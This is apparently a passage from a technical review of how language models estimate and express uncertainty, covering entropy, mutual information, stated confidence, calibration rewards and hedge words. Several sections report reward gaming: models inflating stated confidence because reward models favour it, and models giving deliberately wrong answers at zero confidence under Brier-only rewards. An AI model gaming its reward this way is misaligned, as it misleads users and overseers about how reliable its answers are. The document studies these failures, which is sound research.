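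Ignorance can also be miscounted as ambiguity. If a question is already clear, the second model can only reword it. Taparia and colleagues measured how much answers varied over five paraphrases of a question and called this input ambiguity, but it predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.761. A model that knew the answer would presumably give it under any wording. If rewordings stand in for clarifications, disagreement between the answers to them counts towards the mutual information, and a rule based on the remaining uncertainty leaves out a useful sign of error.

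Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, combines clarifications with the spectral method to produce a set of candidate answers instead of one. Azizi suggests that the system abstain or look up more information when the epistemic part dominates, and ask for clarification when the aleatoric part does. But weighting the epistemic part separately left the sets about the same size. The sets also contained the reference answer only 65% of the time on average, partly because the model sometimes didn't produce that answer in any sample, a problem that no way of dividing up the variation among the samples can fix.

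### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues introduced repeated prompting in 2024. The software adds one of the model's earlier answers to the prompt and submits the question again, without using an ensemble or clarifications. A model that has learned two good answers should keep giving both in the same proportions, but one that is guessing is more likely to repeat the answer it has just seen. The mutual information between the earlier and later answers measures how much the later one depends on the earlier one.

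Suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time, and is then asked again with its first answer in the prompt. If the second answer is still evenly split whichever answer the prompt contains, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25 and the mutual information is 0. If the model repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. High values therefore indicate ignorance, as they do with an ensemble.

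Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted the technique to computer programs. They sampled five programs for each problem, added each one to the prompt and recorded the probability the model then assigned to the others. They counted two programs as the same answer if a tool that analyses programs on symbolic inputs found no difference in their behaviour within ten seconds. They normalised the programs' probabilities by length.

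On the easy problems of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, Sharma and David found a correlation of −0.22 between the mutual information of GPT-3.5's programs and the share of tests that the top program passed. Their score for entropy had a correlation of −0.56. With CodeGen, a small model from Salesforce, the correlations were −0.17 for mutual information and −0.24 for entropy. They suggest that mutual information did worse because the problems contained no ambiguity for it to separate from ignorance. Their abstention rule used only the entropy scores.

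This comparison is weak evidence. The paper's entropy formula adds up the groups' negative log-probabilities without weighting them by probability, so it comes closer to counting groups than to measuring entropy. In the paper's worked example for mutual information, three groups of programs score 2.18, but the mutual information between two variables with three values each cannot exceed log 3, which is 1.10 nats.

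### When several answers are right

Tomov and colleagues ask whether entropy and mutual information can identify ignorance at all once a question has several right answers. They compare the model's answer distribution p with a true distribution p*, which divides the probability among the correct answers, and split the cross-entropy between the two:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the aleatoric part. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part and is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one.

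If only one answer is correct, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −log p(correct answer). High entropy then guarantees ignorance. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.5 nats, for example, whichever answer is correct can't have a probability above 0.8. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the model knows the answer to a particular question, since it may be certain of a wrong one, but such errors can't be frequent if its average loss (the average of −log p for the correct answer) is low. Suppose that a model puts at least 0.9 on one answer in 80% of its predictions, and that its average loss is 0.23. Each error among these confident predictions has a loss of at least 2.30, so at most about one in eight of them can be wrong. This fits the poor results for entropy on questions about obscure people, where a small model has a high average loss and confident errors can therefore be more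 frequent.

The same reasoning applies to ensembles. Mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, so high mutual information implies high entropy, which implies a low probability for the correct answer. Like the guarantee for entropy, this one holds only when the question has a single correct answer.

When a question can have several correct answers, a model's distribution over answers does not determine its epistemic uncertainty. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has no epistemic uncertainty if both are equally right and 0.69 nats of it if only one is right. The distribution is the same in both cases, so no score that depends only on it can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that for any prediction over K answers, there is one possible true distribution that it matches exactly and another from which its divergence is at least log K.

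An ensemble offers more information than a single distribution, but they also have a counterexample to treating its mutual information as a measure of ignorance. Suppose A and B are equally good answers, and one model always answers A while the other always answers B. The mutual information is then as high as it can be, even though the average of the two models is exactly right. This pair, the first in the worked example above, shows that disagreement doesn't have to mean ignorance, since each model may have settled on a different correct answer.

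To see how often this matters in practice, they needed questions with a known p*. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA and reworded them to ask for exactly one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They estimated p* by counting the English Wikipedia passages that state each answer, using a language model to check each passage. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or shares of 0.67 and 0.33. The final set has 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

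Each score below is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher signal also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. The first three rows are averages over the base and instruct (instruction-tuned) versions of the three models. The last row is the ensemble of all three.

| Signal | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruct | MAQA, base | MAQA, instruct | AmbigQA, base | AmbigQA, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
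| Semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Mutual information performs at chance on MAQA, whose questions are the kind its advocates recommend it for. Repeated prompting, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed for such questions, is hardly better than semantic entropy. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the signals even pointed the wrong way, with high entropy accompanying low epistemic uncertainty. Larger models don't help either. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that small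 models often haven't learned any of the answers and guess, so their entropy still reflects ignorance.

The results are less discouraging for abstention than the table suggests. An abstention rule only has to separate questions with high epistemic uncertainty (here, a divergence of at least log 2) from the rest. On this easier task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA with the base version of Gemma 3 12B, but it stayed at 0.56 on MAQA.

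More basically, an abstention rule doesn't require a model to match Wikipedia's proportions. A model that always answers "Elsa" has a divergence of about 0.9 nats, because it never mentions Anna, and would count as uncertain under that threshold. But its answer is always right, so it has no reason to decline. The study shows convincingly that these signals don't measure distance from the true distribution. An operator would want to know whether they separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones when several are acceptable, and the study doesn't directly test that.

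Clarifications don't solve the problem either. They help if a question has several meanings, but the fire triangle has three components under any clarification. If a model knows all three and names each one a third of the time, clarification ensembling attributes none of the entropy to ambiguous wording and all 1.10 nats to ignorance. Hou and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the input's ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

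No study seems to compare mutual information on a base model and on the same model after RLHF alone. The base and instruct columns above come closest, but the instruct versions had supervised tuning as well as preference optimisation, and the ensemble combines models from three developers with different training recipes. On TriviaQA, the average score of semantic entropy was 0.86 with the base models and 0.78 with the instruct versions, while mutual information rose from 0.85 to 0.87. Tomov and colleagues found that instruct models often give the same answer every time, which leaves little variation within a model to measure, but three such models can still disagree with one another. If that explains the difference, an ensemble of separately trained chat models is useful mainly for questions with one right answer, though its advocates recommend it for a different reason.

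## The case for asking the model how confident it is

After answering a question, a model can assess its answer by comparing it with alternatives or checking it against a source in the prompt, without further sampling. Comparing samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, but the model may still rate that answer as doubtful when asked. Judging an answer may also be easier than producing one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and found that larger models were better at judging their own answers. They took this to suggest that verification improves faster with size than answer quality does.

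Asking is also practical, because many companies sell access to models without revealing token probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could compute a token-probability score for only one of three models, Llama 3 8B, because the services for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not support it. An operator using either of those two models has to sample repeatedly or ask the model how confident it is, and asking is much cheaper.

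### Forms of the question

The question can take four main forms:

- **A number.** The prompt asks for the probability that the answer is correct, on a scale such as 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100.
- **A phrase from a fixed scale.** The model chooses an expression between "almost no chance" and "almost certain", and the software converts it to a number.
- **P(True).** This is the probability of the token for "true" when the software asks whether a proposed answer is true or false.
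- **P(IK), for "I know".** A classifier attached to the model predicts, before the model answers, whether it will answer correctly.

The model states its confidence as a number or phrase in its text output, so this method works with any service. An operator without token probabilities can estimate P(True) by asking the same true-or-false question many times. P(IK) requires access to the model's internal activations.

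Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) worked better when the prompt first showed the model several of its other sampled answers. Adding worked examples of the task to the prompt improved calibration but did little to improve discrimination. Calibration was worse without examples partly because the models tend to find their own samples plausible.

The training target for P(IK) was the share of correct answers among many sampled for each question, so a question that the model gets right in 6 of 10 attempts has a target of 0.6. A system can use P(IK) to decline before it writes anything. A classifier trained on trivia also helped to identify the arithmetic and programming questions that the model could answer, but its probabilities were badly calibrated on those questions. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source, which suggests that the classifier had learned more than a list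 of familiar topics. It may still partly measure how hard a question is for any model, since two models of similar ability were only somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's. P(IK) is closer to the correctness probes discussed under entropy than to asking the model how confident it is, because it depends on a classifier that learned from labelled answers.

### "Just Ask for Calibration"

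The best-known evidence for asking comes from models trained with RLHF. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) worried that RLHF had made the probabilities chat models assign to their answers less reliable, so *Just Ask for Calibration* tested whether the models could state better ones when asked. It tested five models that are now obsolete (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat) on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and 817 from TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

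Tian and colleagues' main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). The software groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Tian and colleagues mention squaring the gaps, so it is safest to compare their figures only with one another.

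In the table below, "sampled" is the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, and "stated" is the probability the model gave with a single guess. Lower values are better.

| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
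| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each usually reduced the error further, to 0.056 for GPT-4 on SciQ. Expressing confidence in phrases worked about as well as using numbers, but asking the model to reason step by step first did not help. Small changes in the prompt could matter a lot. ChatGPT's error on TriviaQA was 0.068 when it gave its answer and confidence in one turn, but 0.131 when it gave its confidence in the next turn.

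Many later papers cite this study as showing that stated confidence is better than token probabilities after RLHF, but there are two reasons for caution. One is that the "sampled" column contains the share of ten samples that agree, which is a coarse estimate, rather than token probabilities, which most of these services did not provide. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is 1, and the study's rescaling formula can't correct it because the formula leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. Tian and colleagues did try 20 samples with ChatGPT, however, and found no meaningful improvement.

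The other reason, which matters more for abstention, is that asking gave numbers closer to the true rates of being right but often did not rank the answers any better. The study also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which shows how useful a signal is for choosing which questions to answer (though it also rises with the model's overall accuracy). On this measure, stated confidence with one guess beat the sampled score in only four of ten comparisons on TriviaQA and SciQ. With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the area fell from 0.865 to 0.793, although the calibration error halved.

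TruthfulQA was the exception. Asking for confidence raised the area with four of the five models, and GPT-4's rose from 0.462 to 0.622. One would expect asking to help on this dataset, because a model may repeat a popular misconception in every sample and still state a lower confidence in it.

### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with exact token probabilities and the same models before and after RLHF. Results from related tests are mixed, as were Vashurin and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini results, described in the section on entropy.

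Zong and colleagues used stated confidence to decide when a model should abstain on PopQA, the set of questions about obscure people and things. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53.3% of those wrong. When they ranked its answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56.4%, the error rate fell to 32.3%. This withheld 66% of the wrong answers and kept 82% of the right ones. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, keeping about 71% of the answers reduced the error rate from 44.4% to 33.0%. These are large gains from one extra number per answer, but about a third of the accepted answers were still wrong. On Llama 3 8B, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues had usually found with sampled estimates.

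Reinforcement learning for reasoning can make stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Both were badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.37 and 0.36. A model's probabilities can therefore contain information that its stated confidence lacks, but this model had no RLHF, so the result doesn't show the effect of preference tuning.

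### Why stated confidence bunches near the top

The usual complaint about stated confidence is that models give nearly every answer a high score, which makes it hard to separate the answers with a threshold. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in two chat models on a multiple-choice test of common sense. On a scale from 0 to 10, versions with preference optimisation gave mostly high scores, while versions with only supervised tuning used more of the scale.

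Researchers suspected that reward models favor stated confidence, and tested this with RewardBench, a dataset of paired replies in which one is preferred and the other rejected. They added a random confidence score to two copies of the same reply, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the dataset marked the reply as rejected. When a rejected reply had a high confidence score and the preferred reply had a low one, the reward models chose the rejected reply much more often than they did without the confidence scores. A language model tuned against such a reward model can therefore increase its reward by stating more confidence, whether or not its answers improve.

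The effect on the trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that standard RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common RLHF algorithm) worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B it lowered the ECE in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompt. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, for instance, the ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. The model was overconfident throughout, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives its approximate average confidence, which was already 98.5% before RLHF and rose to 99.6%.

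The bias is clearer in one of their control runs, which used the ordinary reward model and asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. With Llama 3 8B, this run had a higher ECE than the supervised version in 9 of 12 combinations. On TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, its ECE was 0.554, compared with 0.444 for the supervised version. RLHF seems to inflate stated confidence most when the training prompts include requests for a confidence score.

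They proposed two remedies. In one, they tune the reward model further so that it prefers high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. In the other, they remove the confidence score s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) before the reward model sees the reply, and then adjust the resulting reward r̂:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where Δ is a running average of recent rewards. A reply that scores 0.6 above average gains 0.48 if the model states a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.48 if it states 0.1. For a reply that scores below average, stating high confidence reduces the reward.

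This improves calibration and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't reward honesty about moderate uncertainty. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model that expects its reply to score even slightly above average gets the highest reward by stating full confidence. The ranking results are correspondingly weak. On the common-sense questions, the second remedy reduced Llama 3's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, but its AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.584. On SciQ, the ECE also fell, but the AUROC dropped from 0.651 to 0.589.

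### Training a model to report honestly

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is proper. Damani and colleagues combined it with a reward for correctness and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence q, it receives

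- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer;
- −q² for a wrong one.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 0.6, the reward is 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If its stated confidence is 1, the reward is 1 or −1, and the expected reward falls to 0.20. Understating confidence also lowers the expected reward, to 0.35 for a stated confidence of 0.5. If the reward depended only on correctness, the expected reward would be 0.60 whatever the stated confidence.

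In general, if p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if q equals p, so honest reporting is best. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove the same for other bounded proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score is unbounded and can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt.

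On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while lowering accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. The token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72. On six datasets that neither model had trained on, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better, with an average AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities. Its calibration transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.21, but this was less than half the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness. An operator would therefore need some labelled questions from the intended use to set a threshold.

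In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is RLCR's reward written differently. Training with this reward reduced the model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

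Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations at the point where it writes its confidence. Before training, the model stated high confidence for both right and wrong answers. After training, it stated low confidence for many wrong answers, and the activations formed a cleaner gradient from low to high confidence. The researchers conclude that the model already had a weak confidence signal and learned to express it through training. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't settle whether the signal concerns correctness or only the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

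The same group trained another version to write a marker, "<uncertain>", whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), or when p is below about 0.57. This training fixes one threshold in the model, whereas a numerical confidence lets each operator choose a threshold later. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%, which still left 41% without a warning.

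### Rewards that teach a model to give up

The balance between correctness and calibration in the reward matters because a model rewarded on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on this reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

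Adding a reward for correctness isn't always enough. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model expects 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A question with a 30% chance of success then yields −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence yields 0. On a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed, Tan and colleagues found these accuracies:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
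|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with a Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with a double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The relative loss was greatest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. Models trained on rewards of this kind sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This may be reasonable for abstention, because the double penalty amounts to Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.5, but the trained model did not apply that rule well. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, training for correctness alone gave accuracies of 39 to 53%. The double penalty brought accuracy to almost zero even on the easy problems, though the model must have had a better than even chance of getting some of them right.

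Tan and colleagues link stated confidence to exams like the one described under the reject rule to show which rewards avoid this problem. An exam with threshold t gives 1 point for a right answer, none for a blank and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so the exam with a penalty of four points has t = 0.8. Stating confidence c is like answering on every exam with a threshold up to c and leaving the question blank on the rest. If each exam has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Any other non-negative weights also give a reward that never favours a deliberately wrong answer, and the weights determine whether slight overconfidence is penalised more or less than slight underconfidence.

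The experiments used three models with at most about 4 billion parameters. Rewards that were more lenient towards overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models, and training for correctness alone produced the most overconfident ones. Accuracy was mostly close to what training for correctness alone achieved, but with the reward that was strictest about overconfidence, accuracy on the easy mathematics problems was 33.1% instead of 53.1%. In theory, a model has no incentive to fail under that reward, but the proofs describe the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach.

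### Certainty copied from a teacher

Newer training methods can inflate stated confidence without any reward model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes replies and learns to match the probabilities a teacher assigns to each token. The teacher is often the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty: Decoupling Capability and Calibration in On-Policy Distillation* (not the paper by Tomov and colleagues with the same main title), Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that the teacher's certainty is justified when its prompt contains the solution. The student learns to express the same certainty, but it won't have the solution when a user asks.

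With one such method, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on science questions rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, while its average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points, and it narrowed in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. It is fairer to say that the models became more accurate but remained badly overconfident than to say, as they do, that distillation made overconfidence worse.

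Qwen3 8B became much worse at ranking its answers by confidence on tasks that required software tools. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This measure gives no credit for ties, so the model probably stated the same confidence for almost every answer. But on the science questions, the same measure rose from 0.307 to 0.387.

The remedy replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. If the student solves a problem in three of eight attempts, the confidence in the training text is set to 0.375, while the reasoning still comes from the teacher's guidance. In effect, the model learns to predict in one attempt the success rate that repeated sampling and checking would have measured. On the tool tasks, this raised the ranking measure from 0.085 to 0.555 and reduced the ECE from 0.321 to 0.228, and accuracy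 rose slightly.

Zhang and colleagues also report a larger loss of accuracy from RLCR than Damani and colleagues, who introduced the method. In their four comparisons, models trained with RLCR were 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly conflict. But an operator who wants well-calibrated confidence from RLCR should check how much it reduces accuracy on the intended task.

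## The case for reading the hedges in ordinary replies

People who are unsure of an answer often show it without being asked, with phrases such as "I think" or "maybe". Tomani and colleagues note that RLHF encourages more human-like replies, so a chat model may also hedge when it is unsure. If it does, a system could decide when to abstain by checking only the reply for such phrases.

Users can also act on hedges directly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an imaginary assistant's replies. Participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the reply began with a hedge. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, and almost as often when it was a plain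 statement. A reply without hedges therefore comes across as confident, whatever the model's probabilities are.

In a second experiment, participants saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though the assistant had gone back to hedging only its wrong answers. A third group saw five needlessly hedged right answers instead, and their accuracy recovered fully, from 66% to 98%. False certainty seems to harm people's choices for longer than needless hedging does, though each group had only 25 people.

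### Counting hedge words

Tomani and colleagues define in-dialogue uncertainty (InDU) as the number of hedge words in a reply. They use a list from *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text* (2020), by Islam, Xiao and Mercer, who wanted to find moments of tension in interviews with survivors of the Rwandan genocide. The list has 76 entries, including verbs ("suppose", "think"), adjectives ("unsure", "unclear"), modal words ("might", "maybe") and approximators ("generally", "usually").

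Here is how a count works on some invented replies, with a list that also includes "may":

| Reply | Hedge words | InDU |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | none | 0 |
| "I think it's Canberra, but it might be Sydney." | think, might | 2 |
| "Penicillin may cause a rash." | may | 1 |
| "It's either Canberra or Sydney." | none | 0 |

The first two scores are right. The third is a false alarm, because "may" is used here for a known side effect that only some patients get, and the speaker can be certain of that. "A football match usually lasts 90 minutes" would cause a false alarm for the same reason. The fourth reply clearly expresses doubt by naming alternatives, which a count of hedging words misses.

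Many hedge words have other senses, so Islam and colleagues wrote grammatical rules to separate them. Their program counts "I suppose he was present" as a hedge, but not "they are supposed to tell me". Three researchers labelled 3,000 interview sentences and judged 247 of them hedged by majority vote. The program found 88.3% of these, but even with the rules and further lists of phrases, only 32.1% of the sentences it flagged were hedged. Tomani and colleagues describe InDU as a plain count without such rules, and say they were not trying to devise a perfect measure of hedging.

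A plain count of hedge words also grows with the length of the reply, gives "might" and "unlikely" the same weight, and depends on which words are on the list. Tomani and colleagues found that the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 70B used different hedge words on unanswerable questions, and that the RLHF version used a wider variety, so one list may suit one version better than the other.

### How hedging differs from stated confidence

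An operator who wants to apply Chow's threshold of 0.8 can at least compare it with a stated confidence of 0.7. A count of two hedge words doesn't correspond to any probability, so the operator has to find a useful cut-off by testing the model on labelled questions. There are also few cut-offs to choose from, because the count is a whole number and many replies score zero.

Hedging is also partly a matter of style. Islam and colleagues point out that people hedge to avoid criticism or evade a question. A chat model may learn to write cautiously about medicine whether or not it can answer correctly. An instruction to be concise could remove most of the hedges without changing which questions the model can answer correctly. Wording also affects the number a model gives when asked for its confidence, but that number is at least meant to measure how likely the answer is to be right.

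A larger problem is that models may not hedge at all. Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty, compared with about 65% when the prompt asked for it. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Hedges made on request therefore carried some information about errors, but models rarely hedged unless asked. Multiple-choice questions may understate how much models hedge, since a one-letter reply leaves little room for it. In Tomani and colleagues' open-ended test, even replies to answerable questions averaged 1.67 hedge words.

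### Why RLHF could push either way

If a user asks what colour iPhone Einstein preferred, a human rater can easily see that the question has no answer, and will probably prefer a reply that says so to one that says "black". For a difficult question about a minor battle, the rater may not know whether doubt is justified and may find a hedged reply less useful. RLHF could then teach a model to hedge on unanswerable questions and to sound certain on answerable ones, including those it gets wrong.

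Some evidence supports both halves of this. Tomani and colleagues found that hedge counts separated unanswerable from answerable questions better after RLHF than before. Zhou and colleagues found that RLHF made models sound more certain on exam questions. They compared three versions of GPT-3 (a base model, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF), using the same kinds of prompt as before. The first two hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, although the chat versions had supervised tuning as well as RLHF.

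To find the cause, they tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, with replies phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements had an average reward of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. This differs from the bias towards high numerical confidence described earlier, because plain statements scored higher than expressions of certainty. Every question had a known answer, so the result doesn't show how the reward model would score an honest "nobody knows".

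Zhou and colleagues also searched the preference data used to train the reward model, which came from four public datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. If the numbers of chosen and rejected texts were equal, about 47% of the texts with hedges and 48% of those with expressions of certainty were chosen. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

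Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but their data show a weaker pattern. The study didn't control for answer quality, so hedged texts might lose slightly more often because their answers are worse. Still, a reward model can turn a small tendency in its data into a large penalty for hedging, and the scores for capital cities suggest that this one did.

### Do hedges match the model's own variability?

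Even if a model hedges often, its hedges may not appear in the right places. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared the wording of an answer with how consistently the model gives it. They used a language model, Gemini Ultra, to rate decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone. To measure the model's confidence, they sampled 20 more answers and took the share that did not contradict the first one. For a reply with one claim,

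faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If 8 of the 20 samples contradict the answer, confidence is 0.6. A plain statement with a decisiveness of 1 then has a faithfulness of 0.6, while a hedged version with a decisiveness of 0.6 has a faithfulness of 1. Hedging an answer that all 20 samples support would lower its faithfulness.

A model that is nearly always consistent could score well without hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sorted answers into ten confidence bands and weighted the bands equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

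The paper tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and on Google search questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain improved the scores of only some models. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and it fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers that varied.

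The test put hedging at a disadvantage in two ways. The prompt's one-sentence limit discourages qualifications. The scores also excluded questions that the models declined, and the instruction to hedge raised the share of declined questions from 1% to 10%. Those refusals may have been the most useful result for an operator interested in abstention.

A hedge can be unfaithful in this sense and still be useful for abstention. When a model repeats an error in every sample, entropy misses it, so a hedge on that error would be valuable, but Yona and colleagues' measure would count the hedge as unfaithful. Their results show that hedges are a poor substitute for sampling, but not whether hedges could add something that sampling misses.

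Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, set a more demanding test. They wanted a model to describe all the answers it might give and how likely each one is, as in "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille". Their metric, SelfReflect, works as follows:

1. The software samples 50 answers to a question and obtains a summary from the model being tested.
2. It samples another answer and hides one word of it.
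3. A second language model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. The score is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over many hidden words and answers.

If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the predictions match and the distance is zero. In 94.2% of cases, the metric ranked good summaries above ones that left out some details or possibilities, and it agreed with human raters nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

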